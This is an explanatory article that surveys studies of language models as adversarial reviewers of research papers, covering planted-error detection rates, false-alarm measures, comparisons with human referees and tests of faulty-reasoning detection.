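# How reliable are language models as adversarial reviewers of technical claims?

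## What is adversarial review by a language model, and how is its reliability measured?

In an adversarial review, the reviewer looks for what is wrong with a claim rather than summarising the text or helping its author improve it. Journal and conference referees have long done this as part of peer review, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too. The user gives the model a paper, proof or proposal and an instruction (the prompt), and the model returns written objections, usually within minutes. People then cite the result as evidence that the work is unsound if the model found a flaw, or sound if it found none. Both inferences depend on how often such reviews catch real flaws and how often they object to things that are fine.

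The practice is already common. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, attached one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. They carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, and most survey respondents called them useful. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, some reviewers used models on their own initiative. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that a detector labelled 15,899 reviews there as fully AI-generated. Emi's company sells the detector, though in a control run on reviews from 2022 it labelled no fully human review as fully AI-generated. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026)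 reports a survey in which 22.5% of reviewers whom the ICML 2026 conference had forbidden to use a model said they had used one. The American Economic Association has announced that its journals will run Refine, a commercial AI tool, as a technical check on papers close to a "revise and resubmit" decision. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many mathematicians now put drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

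### Verdict, criticisms, detection

A model's review can contain a verdict, meaning a score out of ten or a recommendation to accept or reject. It usually lists criticisms, each of which is an objection to one aspect of the paper, such as "the sample has only twelve patients". It may also detect a specific error. Detection is defined only for flaws that somebody already knows about. For example, if equation 7 is known to have the wrong sign, a review detects the error if it points to equation 7 and explains the problem.

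In an invented example, the abstract of a paper on a battery coating claims that the coating cuts capacity loss by 40%, but the results table shows loss falling from 20% to 15%, a 25% cut. A model recommends major revision and lists four criticisms: only three cells per condition, no test at high temperature, no comparison with the standard coating, and no units on one axis. All four are true, and a careful referee might well have given the same verdict, but the review misses the paper's one outright error. Another model could catch the incorrect 40% figure but also raise three objections based on a misreading of the methods and give the paper 8 out of 10.

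Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, measured both the scores that models gave papers and the share of inserted errors they found, using two openly downloadable models and 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Adding the papers' figures to the text raised the scores but lowered the share of errors found. With an ordinary review prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors, while their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including the clear rejects. Both models are well behind the current best, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for measuring scores and error detection separately still holds.

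What the prompt asks for also affects the quality of the output. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, describe an early test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws when asked for a review, but did better when asked to find errors.

### The measures and their denominators

The detection rate is the share of known flaws that a review identifies. It means little alone, since a reviewer that objected to every line of every paper would score 100%. A test therefore also needs sound work, on which mistakes can be counted in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound papers (or sound claims) that the reviewer reports as flawed. The false-flag share is the share of the reviewer's objections that are wrong.

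In a hypothetical test, two models each review 100 papers. Fifty of the papers each contain one error that the tester planted, and the other fifty are sound.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Denominator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors that the review identifies | 50 planted errors | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| False-alarm rate | Sound papers that the model wrongly reports as flawed | 50 sound papers | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) |
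| False-flag share | Wrong objections to the sound papers | All objections to the sound papers | 25 of 250 (10%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |

Model B makes the same mistakes as model A, but it also makes 250 extra remarks that are true and harmless, such as a request to define an abbreviation. These remarks halve its false-flag share to 5%. Its false-alarm rate is the same as model A's because that rate is a share of papers, not remarks. The low false-flag share can make model B look trustworthy even though it wrongly faults two in every five sound papers.

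An author deciding whether to act on a particular objection needs the false-flag share. Someone told only that "the model found an error in this paper" needs the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Published terms make these measures easy to confuse. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports the false-flag share as a "false-positive rate", a phrase that in medical testing means the false-alarm rate. The paper also shows that the false-flag share can rise while the number of wrong flags falls. On machine-learning papers, replacing a one-sentence prompt with a long structured one reduced the wrong flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false-flag share rose from about 9% to 13%.

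Showing that a model's judgement has improved requires both its detection rate and its false alarm rate. If a new prompt raises both, the model may only have lowered its threshold for calling work flawed. Its discrimination, meaning how well it tells flawed work from sound work, improves when detection rises without a matching rise in false alarms.

### Planted errors

Most detection rates come from tests with planted errors. The tester inserts an error into a real paper, has a model review it and checks whether the review names the error. A careful tester also has the model review the original paper to see what it objects to when no error has been planted.

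Zubeldia and colleagues did this with 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended. They made three corrupted copies of each paper, aiming to put four errors in each copy: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation, and one of a general kind, such as a mismatch between methods and results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Models from three companies then voted on whether each review had found each error. To check objections to the clean copies, models read the cited papers when a citation was disputed, and software recomputed numbers and algebra. A human checked the votes on detection for only one paper, so the results depend heavily on the judging models, though these agreed unanimously 93.5% of the time.

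Planting errors in a paper is useful because the right answers are known in advance, but the detection rate then depends on the tester's choice of errors as well as on the reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, set out to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had to start again because the first batch was so easy that the test no longer separated the models. The later errors were harder, partly because Litvak deleted sentences as well as altering them. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make themselves, or how common each type is in real papers, and Litvak considers this the work's most important limitation.

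An error can also be impossible for any reviewer to notice from the paper alone if the edit removes every trace of the correct value. Alharbi guarded against this by leaving contradicting evidence elsewhere in the text or in a figure for each of 145 errors.

A planted-error test without clean copies does not measure false objections. One configuration of GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in Litvak's test, which contained 100 planted errors. Most of the comments must have concerned something else, and nobody checked whether they were right. Some may have been, since the original papers surely had flaws. Even a test with clean copies covers only errors with a definite location and answer. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out novelty, significance, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, which are a good part of what a hostile referee would criticize.

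### Expert rating of criticisms

Expert rating can cover some of those matters, because experts judge whatever the reviewer chose to write. In the largest such study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Humans wrote some of the criticisms and models wrote the rest. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels, and for those with at least marginal significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

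Rating the criticisms in reviews of real papers measures what share of them are false flags. It cannot measure the detection rate, because raters only assess the flaws that reviewers mention. A model could earn excellent ratings for five sound, well-argued criticisms of a paper while missing that its central proof fails.

The ratings are also opinions. Where two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. Even the first figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because the raters called most criticisms correct and so would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is just 0.28. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that handles lopsided ratings better and gives 0.82. The models could also submit at most five criticisms per paper, while the human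 reviews averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe this cap as a stricter bar for the models, but it also let them leave out weaker criticisms.

Some studies have judges compare whole reviews instead. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), an AI judge and former journal editors compared AI reviews with 134 paid human reviews of 124 social-science and other scholarly papers. The study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. A judge can also prefer one review over another when neither found the error that mattered.

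### Agreement with human scores

The easiest test is to compare the model's verdicts with human ones, since conferences such as ICLR publish thousands of scores and decisions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.15 between the scores of AI review agents and those of human reviewers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the real ICLR 2026 reviews, the average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average score from AI-generated reviews. Part of that gap may exist because human reviews far outnumbered generated ones, and an average over more reviews is less noisy.

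Agreement tests can use the number of comments a system makes instead of its scores. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, assuming that weaker papers should draw more comments. The best system they tested made more comments on the weaker paper of a pair 83% of the time. They judged weakness by citations, decisions and reviewer scores, and mostly compared papers from opposite ends of the range, which are easier to rank than two middling papers.

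Agreement with a human verdict doesn't show whether the criticisms behind the verdict were true. Two reviewers can both recommend rejection for different reasons, one sound and the other confused. Human verdicts are also unstable, which is a deeper problem.

### Why matching human verdicts is a weak standard

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Of the 166 papers that completed it, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. One committee accepted 43 papers in total and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

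*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the exercise in 2021 with 882 papers, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

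The two committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. If each had accepted papers at random at the actual rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers, and the second committee would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the first accepted. The actual share of acceptances that the other committee rejected was about a third lower. The committees were more consistent about rejections, as a paper rejected by one had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Still, a model that disagreed with half of a committee's acceptances would be doing about as well as a second committee of human experts.

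Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the noise to individual opinion. They modelled each score as the sum *f* + *b* + *e*, where *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive in common, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer tends to be, and *e* is that reviewer's personal view of that paper. They estimated variances of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *e*, so personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation in scores after correcting for generosity. Even a model that recovered *f* perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only √0.50, or about 0.71, with a single reviewer's corrected score. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, which is so far below this that noise among the human reviewers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

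High agreement between reviewers would also prove little. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They had no ground truth for quality, but they compared review scores with citations seven years later. They found a relation among rejected papers but no significant one among accepted papers, which suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work.

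Conference verdicts are also a poor match for adversarial review because they mostly depend on something other than whether a paper is wrong. In 2021 NeurIPS planned to accept any duplicated paper that at least one committee had accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw. Only four papers were rejected under that exception, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the 203 splits therefore seem to have been about merit or interest. Human reviewers may also miss errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. A model that matched the other 78 reviews would have agreed with nearly all the experts while missing the flaw.

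## How many planted errors do models find?

In the widest comparison so far, Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewer systems on their set of 30 preprints, which contained 357 planted errors. The weakest system found about 1% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and the strongest found 81% of those in the machine-learning papers.

### Twelve reviewers, one set of errors

Six of the twelve systems were single calls to a commercial model. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with two prompts each. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the other was 5,946 words of instructions on what to check. Two more systems used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with the same two prompts. Three were public tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and two small models that anyone can download.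 The last was Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, which combines models from all three companies and reads the cited papers.

The table gives the percentage of errors that eight of these systems found, first in the astrophysics papers and then in the machine-learning papers. The Stanford tool reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
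|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
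| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

The first three rows differ only in the model, and the gap between the best and the worst is 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. Most of the gap comes from errors in mathematics and numbers. With 15 papers in each field, the totals have margins of roughly 6 to 9 points, and the rates for single error types often have margins of 10 to 15, so small differences in the table mean little, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than these margins. A review that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a paper is sound if it comes from GPT-5.5, which missed about 40% of the errors with the short prompt, and almost no evidence if it comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed 88%.

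Citation errors were the hardest type to find. A model that is given only the paper under review cannot look up what a cited source says, and in astrophysics every system except Skepthical missed at least 73% of these errors. They were easier to find in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 58% of them, compared with 18% in astrophysics. A well-read referee could have rejected 14 of the 45 planted errors in machine learning from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this difference accounts for about a quarter of the improvement across the three models with the long prompt. They attribute the rest to the models' greater familiarity with the machine-learning literature.

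The two downloadable models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, found almost none of the planted errors. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained further on about 79,000 reviews from two machine-learning conferences, yet it did no better on machine-learning papers than on astrophysics papers. Training on human reviews may teach a model to write like a referee without teaching it to check anything. That can't be the whole explanation, because the PaperAudit-Bench detector comes from a project devoted to finding errors and did about as badly. Small size alone doesn't explain the poor results either. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer built on a model that also has 8 billion parameters. It found 27% of the errors in 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Three review systems running on a model about fifty times larger found 15% to 21%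 of the same errors.

### Subtle, clear and blatant errors

Zubeldia and colleagues graded the planted errors in their test by severity. A subtle numerical error changed a ratio in the abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while the body of the paper still gave 0.34. A blatant one changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract to 140, when the paper analysed 14. A blatant mathematical error replaced the textbook formula γ² = 1/(1 − v²) with γ² = 1/√(1 − v²). A blatant citation error misreported a published upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons as a lower bound.

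The next table averages over all the systems except the two small models, which didn't find a meaningful number of errors. Each cell again gives the percentage for astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.7 / 21.5 | 13.1 / 31.1 | 24.3 / 51.9 |
| Numbers | 53.6 / 57.0 | 58.7 / 69.6 | 72.0 / 71.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.3 / 54.8 | 40.4 / 58.5 | 59.3 / 64.4 |
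| General | 53.5 / 71.1 | 41.0 / 45.2 | 69.3 / 80.7 |

Some systems found blatant errors much more often than subtle ones. GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt found every blatant numerical error in both fields, but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning.

The general errors are an exception to the pattern, because the systems found more of the "subtle" ones than of the "clear" ones. The subtle general errors were cosmetic. One edit changed "effect" to "affect", and another broke a cross-reference so that the text pointed to "section ?". The clear ones included unsupported claims, such as an inserted remark that shorter baselines had performed badly "in our preliminary checks", which appear nowhere else in the paper. A typo counts as much as invented evidence in the total rates. Cosmetic errors make up only about a twelfth of all the errors, so they don't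 distort the totals much, but they inflate the rates in the general column.

Detections of different errors in the same paper were also roughly independent, so the fact that a review caught one real mistake is little evidence that it would have caught another.

### How the judges decided

The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, used the list of planted errors and decided by majority. When they were unsure or split, Sonnet rechecked the verdict using the whole paper. It rechecked about a third of the verdicts, and this reversed 2.7% of all verdicts.

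Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether judges favoured reviewers from the same company and found no such bias. The human check, which covered only one paper, did find a small bias towards crediting detections. An author who could not see the panel's verdicts agreed with 127 of 132 of them. In the other five cases, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected. The overall detection rate on that paper was 34.8% by the panel's verdicts and 31.1% by the author's, so the published rates may be a few points too high.

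### Objections to the clean copies

Most systems had a false-flag share below 10% on the clean copies. In astrophysics, every system except the two small models was below 9%. In machine learning, the three commercial models with the long prompt had shares of 11.5% to 22.7%.

These are shares of flags, and the share of papers with at least one wrong flag can be much larger. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 12 wrong flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, which is about 9% of its flags and an average of 0.8 per paper. If the 12 had fallen on the papers at random, about 56% of the papers would have received at least one (1 − (14/15)¹² ≈ 0.56). The actual number of papers could be anywhere from one to twelve, depending on how the wrong flags clustered.

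A low share can also mean that a reviewer attempted little. Claude Opus 4.7 in astrophysics (1.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning (3.5%) had two of the lowest shares, both with the one-sentence prompt. With that prompt, the models raised almost no objections to mathematics or numbers, where reviewers make mistakes more easily. Gemini's detection rate in machine learning with the same prompt was 11%.

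Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems combined, 30% of them were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. They made up half of the wrong objections in both fields. An author therefore has good reason to redo the algebra before accepting a model's claim that a derivation contains an error.

The figures for wrong flags are less reliable than the detection rates. To measure detection, the judges checked whether each review mentioned a listed error, and their votes correlated at 0.90 or more. They had no such list for general objections to the clean copies, and the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. No human checked those verdicts. Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical objections with Skepthical's own mathematics module. Any mistakes in that module would distort the 30% and 67% figures,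 and could favor Skepthical because its objections went through the same module.

### Two older models and errors with a guaranteed contradiction

Detection rates are much lower in Alharbi's test, at 12.1% overall with an ordinary review prompt. The two reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, can read images as well as text. The errors planted in 55 of the ICLR submissions were of three kinds: numbers in the abstract or introduction that conflict with the results, reversed conclusions or trends, and descriptions that do not match the figure.

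Both models found a larger share of the errors visible within one sentence than of those that require comparing passages, which may be pages apart. The single-sentence errors made a statistical claim plainly invalid, for example by adding "p = 0.08" to a sentence that called a result significant. Working from the text alone, Pixtral found 67% of these and Qwen 28%. When a number in the abstract contradicted a table, Pixtral found 36% of the errors and Qwen 1%. Neither model found any reversed trends, such as the claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

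Both models did worse when they received the figures as well as the text. Qwen found 11% of the planted errors without the figures and 6% with them, while Pixtral found 18% and 14%. The odds of finding an error were about 1.5 times as high without the figures. Nine of the errors could be caught only by looking at a figure, and neither model reliably caught any error by checking the image. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received, so a comment about a figure from either model doesn't show that it examined the figure.

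### Contradictions near and far from the main claim

The largest of these tests, the Contradiction Benchmark from *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), has 1,164 planted errors in 257 papers from five conferences in machine learning and related fields. A model first turned each paper into a graph of claims, evidence, methods and experimental details, with links showing what supports what. Another model then rewrote one passage to contradict the original point, and the team compiled a new copy of the paper for each contradiction. The benchmark measures an error's severity by the number of links between the altered point and the nearest main claim.

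In one paper, the edit at distance 0 reversed a main claim that an image model could defend itself against manipulated inputs without outside help. The edit at distance 3 changed experimental settings, for example raising the number of defensive steps from 2 to 5.

Teo and colleagues compared their review system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 to read a paper in three passes, with three earlier systems built on OpenAI models. Theirs found more than 70% of the contradictions at distance 0, about four times as many as the next best system. All the systems generally found fewer as the distance grew. Teo and colleagues take this as a sign that their severity scale works, but the systems may instead find fewer because minor details are often stated just once, and a reader can catch a changed setting only if another passage still gives or implies the old value.

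The comparison with the earlier systems also changes several things at once. One of those systems, LLM-Review, normally runs on GPT-4.1 and cuts papers off after 6,500 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), so it misses much of the text. When Teo and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4, its detection rate rose considerably, which they attribute to the model. But they also removed the cutoff, so some of the gain probably came from the additional text. However, while building their own system, they noticed that models understood long inputs less well, which may partly explain why models did worse with figures in Alharbi's test.

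The judge in this benchmark, OpenAI's o3, was strict. It credited a detection on unaltered papers only 0.1% of the time, but it recognised only 86.8% of the genuine detections in a sample of 50 reviews. If it missed the same proportion throughout, a measured detection rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 81%.

### Why the rates run from 1% to 81%

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures shows little. Comparisons within a study are more useful because they hold most things fixed.

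The choice of model matters most, changing detection by about 50 percentage points when the papers, errors and one-sentence prompt were the same. The prompt matters too. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the machine-learning errors with the long instructions and 64% of the same errors with the one-sentence prompt.

The tester's choice of errors can change a score even when the reviewer stays the same. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. It found 22% of the citation errors, and leaving those out would have raised its score to 73%. The most extreme example is the first batch of errors that Litvak had to discard.

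The measured rate also depends on the scoring rule. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review gave both its location and its nature, with a quotation to support the verdict. In the test reported by *ProReviewer*, the review had to list the error among the paper's weaknesses, and some of the system's failures were errors it had recorded in its working log but left out of the final review. The strict rule seems right, because a user who reads only the review would miss those errors too, but a looser rule would have given a higher rate.

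Teo and colleagues counted a contradiction as found if any one of four reviews caught it, so someone who runs only one review should expect a lower rate. If each review independently finds an error with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Four independent reviews that each find 26% of the errors would together find 70%. Repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same errors, so the single-review rate behind a four-review score of 70% must lie between 26% and 70%. Teo and colleagues' system still beat the others by more than 20 points on average when it wrote only one review, so the four-review rule does not explain its lead.

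### How many do human referees find?

Medical journals ran the same kind of test on human reviewers much earlier. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

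*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer was to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%, and training made little difference. Reviewers varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so one reviewer might easily find one major error and another four.

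In that trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted the biased randomization of patients, the most commonly noticed error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Even so, many reviewers recommended rejection without noticing this error, or noticed it and did not recommend rejection.

None of these studies gave the same corrupted papers to both people and models, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 found 60% to 81% of the errors, two or three times the share a medical referee found, but the errors were different. The *BMJ* reviewers had to notice faults in how a study was designed and run, while about half of the errors in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues were altered numbers or equations. Journals also usually ask more than one referee. By the formula above, three independent referees who each find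 30% of the errors would together find 66%, though real referees would find fewer because they tend to notice the same conspicuous faults.

People may catch far fewer than 30% of plain inconsistencies. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Checking every number against every other is tedious, and a model probably has a large advantage over an unaided reader here. The case that models beat referees at finding faults of method is much weaker.

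### Planted errors and natural ones

An author who makes a mistake usually carries it forward. If a sign is wrong in equation 7, the author derives equation 8 from the wrong version, the code may implement it, and the abstract reports the result, so the paper is wrong but consistent. A planted error normally changes only one passage, so the correct version often remains elsewhere in the paper and contradicts it, as it always does in Alharbi's test. Such a test largely measures how well a model spots inconsistencies. Detection rates could be much lower for errors that authors have carried through a whole paper.

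The wording can also reveal planted errors. Models wrote the alterations in the Contradiction Benchmark, and people who rated 50 of them found that 34% did not flow from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer might notice the awkward passage and find the contradiction that way.

Another difference is that many natural flaws are things missing from the paper, such as a control group or an explanation of why patients dropped out. Most of these tests plant errors only by changing or adding text, though Litvak also deleted some.

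Teo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on natural errors, because they ran the same review systems on 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server. The judge compared each review with the author's stated reason for withdrawal. Their own system identified exactly the same problem in 16% of the papers and a similar one in 26%. The three earlier systems identified exactly the same problem in 2% to 9% of the papers and a similar one in 5% to 18%.

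The drop from more than 70% on planted contradictions of a main claim to 16% or 26% on real errors probably overstates how much worse the system is at finding real errors. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning conferences. It normally treats only the first ten pages as the main text, and the withdrawn papers ran to as many as 30, so some of the errors may have been on pages it never read. Some withdrawal notes were also too vague to match against the reviews. In one case the author wrote only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and the judge did not count an exact match even though the system had questioned the lemma's proof.

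Every paper in this set was withdrawn because somebody found the mistake, so even this set cannot show how models perform on natural errors that nobody has noticed yet.

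## Do models catch faulty reasoning or only checkable slips?

Some flaws in a paper are slips, which can be caught by doing a calculation or checking another passage. Others are faulty inferences, where the numbers are right but the conclusion does not follow from them. The detection rates reported so far are mostly for slips. Three of the four error types that Zubeldia and colleagues tested were errors in mathematics, numbers and citations, and Teo and colleagues planted statements that contradicted the original text. A model could do well on both tests and still accept a faulty inference.

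### One result, two flaws

Suppose 120 nurses install a sleep app. The 60 who open it on most nights sleep 7.1 hours on average, and the other 60 sleep 6.4 hours. The difference is 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes.

If the abstract gives the difference as 52 minutes, that is a slip. A reviewer can find it by subtraction, without knowing anything about sleep.

Now suppose the abstract correctly says 42 minutes but concludes that the app lengthens sleep. The arithmetic is right and the paper doesn't contradict itself. But the nurses chose how often to open the app, and perhaps those on day shifts both slept longer and had more time to use it. To object, a reviewer has to think of an explanation that the paper never mentions and then check whether the study's design rules it out. This objection is also more serious, because it leaves the paper's main claim unsupported, while correcting the slip changes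 only one number.

The boundary between faulty reasoning and checkable slips is blurred. If authors claimed that an app helps all shift workers, a reviewer could catch the overreach by comparing the claim with the list of participants, which is barely harder than checking a sum.

### Breaking one link in an argument

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built a test for faulty inferences. They treat a paper's argument, which they call its research logic, as a hierarchy in which experiments produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. In the sleep study, the result is the two averages, the conclusion is that frequent users slept longer, and the finding is that the app lengthens sleep. A finding is sound only if all of its conclusions are sound and together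 support it, and a conclusion depends on its results in the same way. Judging the experimental method takes outside knowledge, but a careful reader can check the other links mostly from the paper itself.

The test has five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracts the findings, conclusions and results from a published paper and records which supports which.
2. It breaks one link. It may overstate a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. It may add an invented result to a conclusion, such as a 7% gain that the authors never measured. Or it may weaken a result so that the conclusion no longer follows, for example by changing a score from 0.907 to 0.807.
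3. It rewrites the affected passages so that they read smoothly and leaves the rest of the paper alone.
4. A second model makes harmless changes to other copies of the paper, such as switching between British and American spelling or moving the tables to the end.
5. The system under test reviews the original and all the altered copies.

Dycke and Gurevych then compare the reviews by the number of comments about soundness, the share of statements that are positive, and the overall score. For each measure, they average the change from the review of the original paper to the review of an altered copy. They average the broken and harmless copies separately because a model's review changes a little whenever the text does. If a reviewer notices the broken logic, the two averages should differ.

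The final set had 133 papers from conferences on AI and language processing, with 391 broken copies and 540 harmless ones. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. But they often disagreed about individual edits, some of which only added an ambiguous word such as "significant".

Dycke and Gurevych tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, a smaller DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4. They also tested three dedicated review systems: TreeReview, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which their developers trained on peer reviews. Broken logic had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures for any of these reviewers.

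That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the reviews were noisy. Even after a harmless edit, the new review shared only about 27% to 57% of its points with the old one, depending on the system. If a reviewer noticed one flaw in five and lowered the score by 1 each time, its average score would fall by only 0.2, which the noise could easily hide.

Dycke and Gurevych checked that their method can detect an effect. They made an artificial reviewer that always mentions the flaw and lowers the score, and the test detected the effect on all three measures. But this shows only that the test can detect a reviewer that notices every flaw. The artificial reviewer also paraphrased existing reviews instead of writing new ones, so its output probably varied less than a real system's.

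### The same flaws, counted one by one

The test in *ProReviewer* is more direct, because it measures whether each review names the planted flaw. Its 115 papers come from Dycke and Gurevych's set, and each has three broken versions. The table gives detection rates by type of edit, with the paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, in the first row. AI-Scientist-v2, TreeReview and AgentReview used a model with 397 billion parameters, and the other systems used one with 8 billion.

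| Review system | Overstated or reversed finding | Weakened result | Unsupported conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

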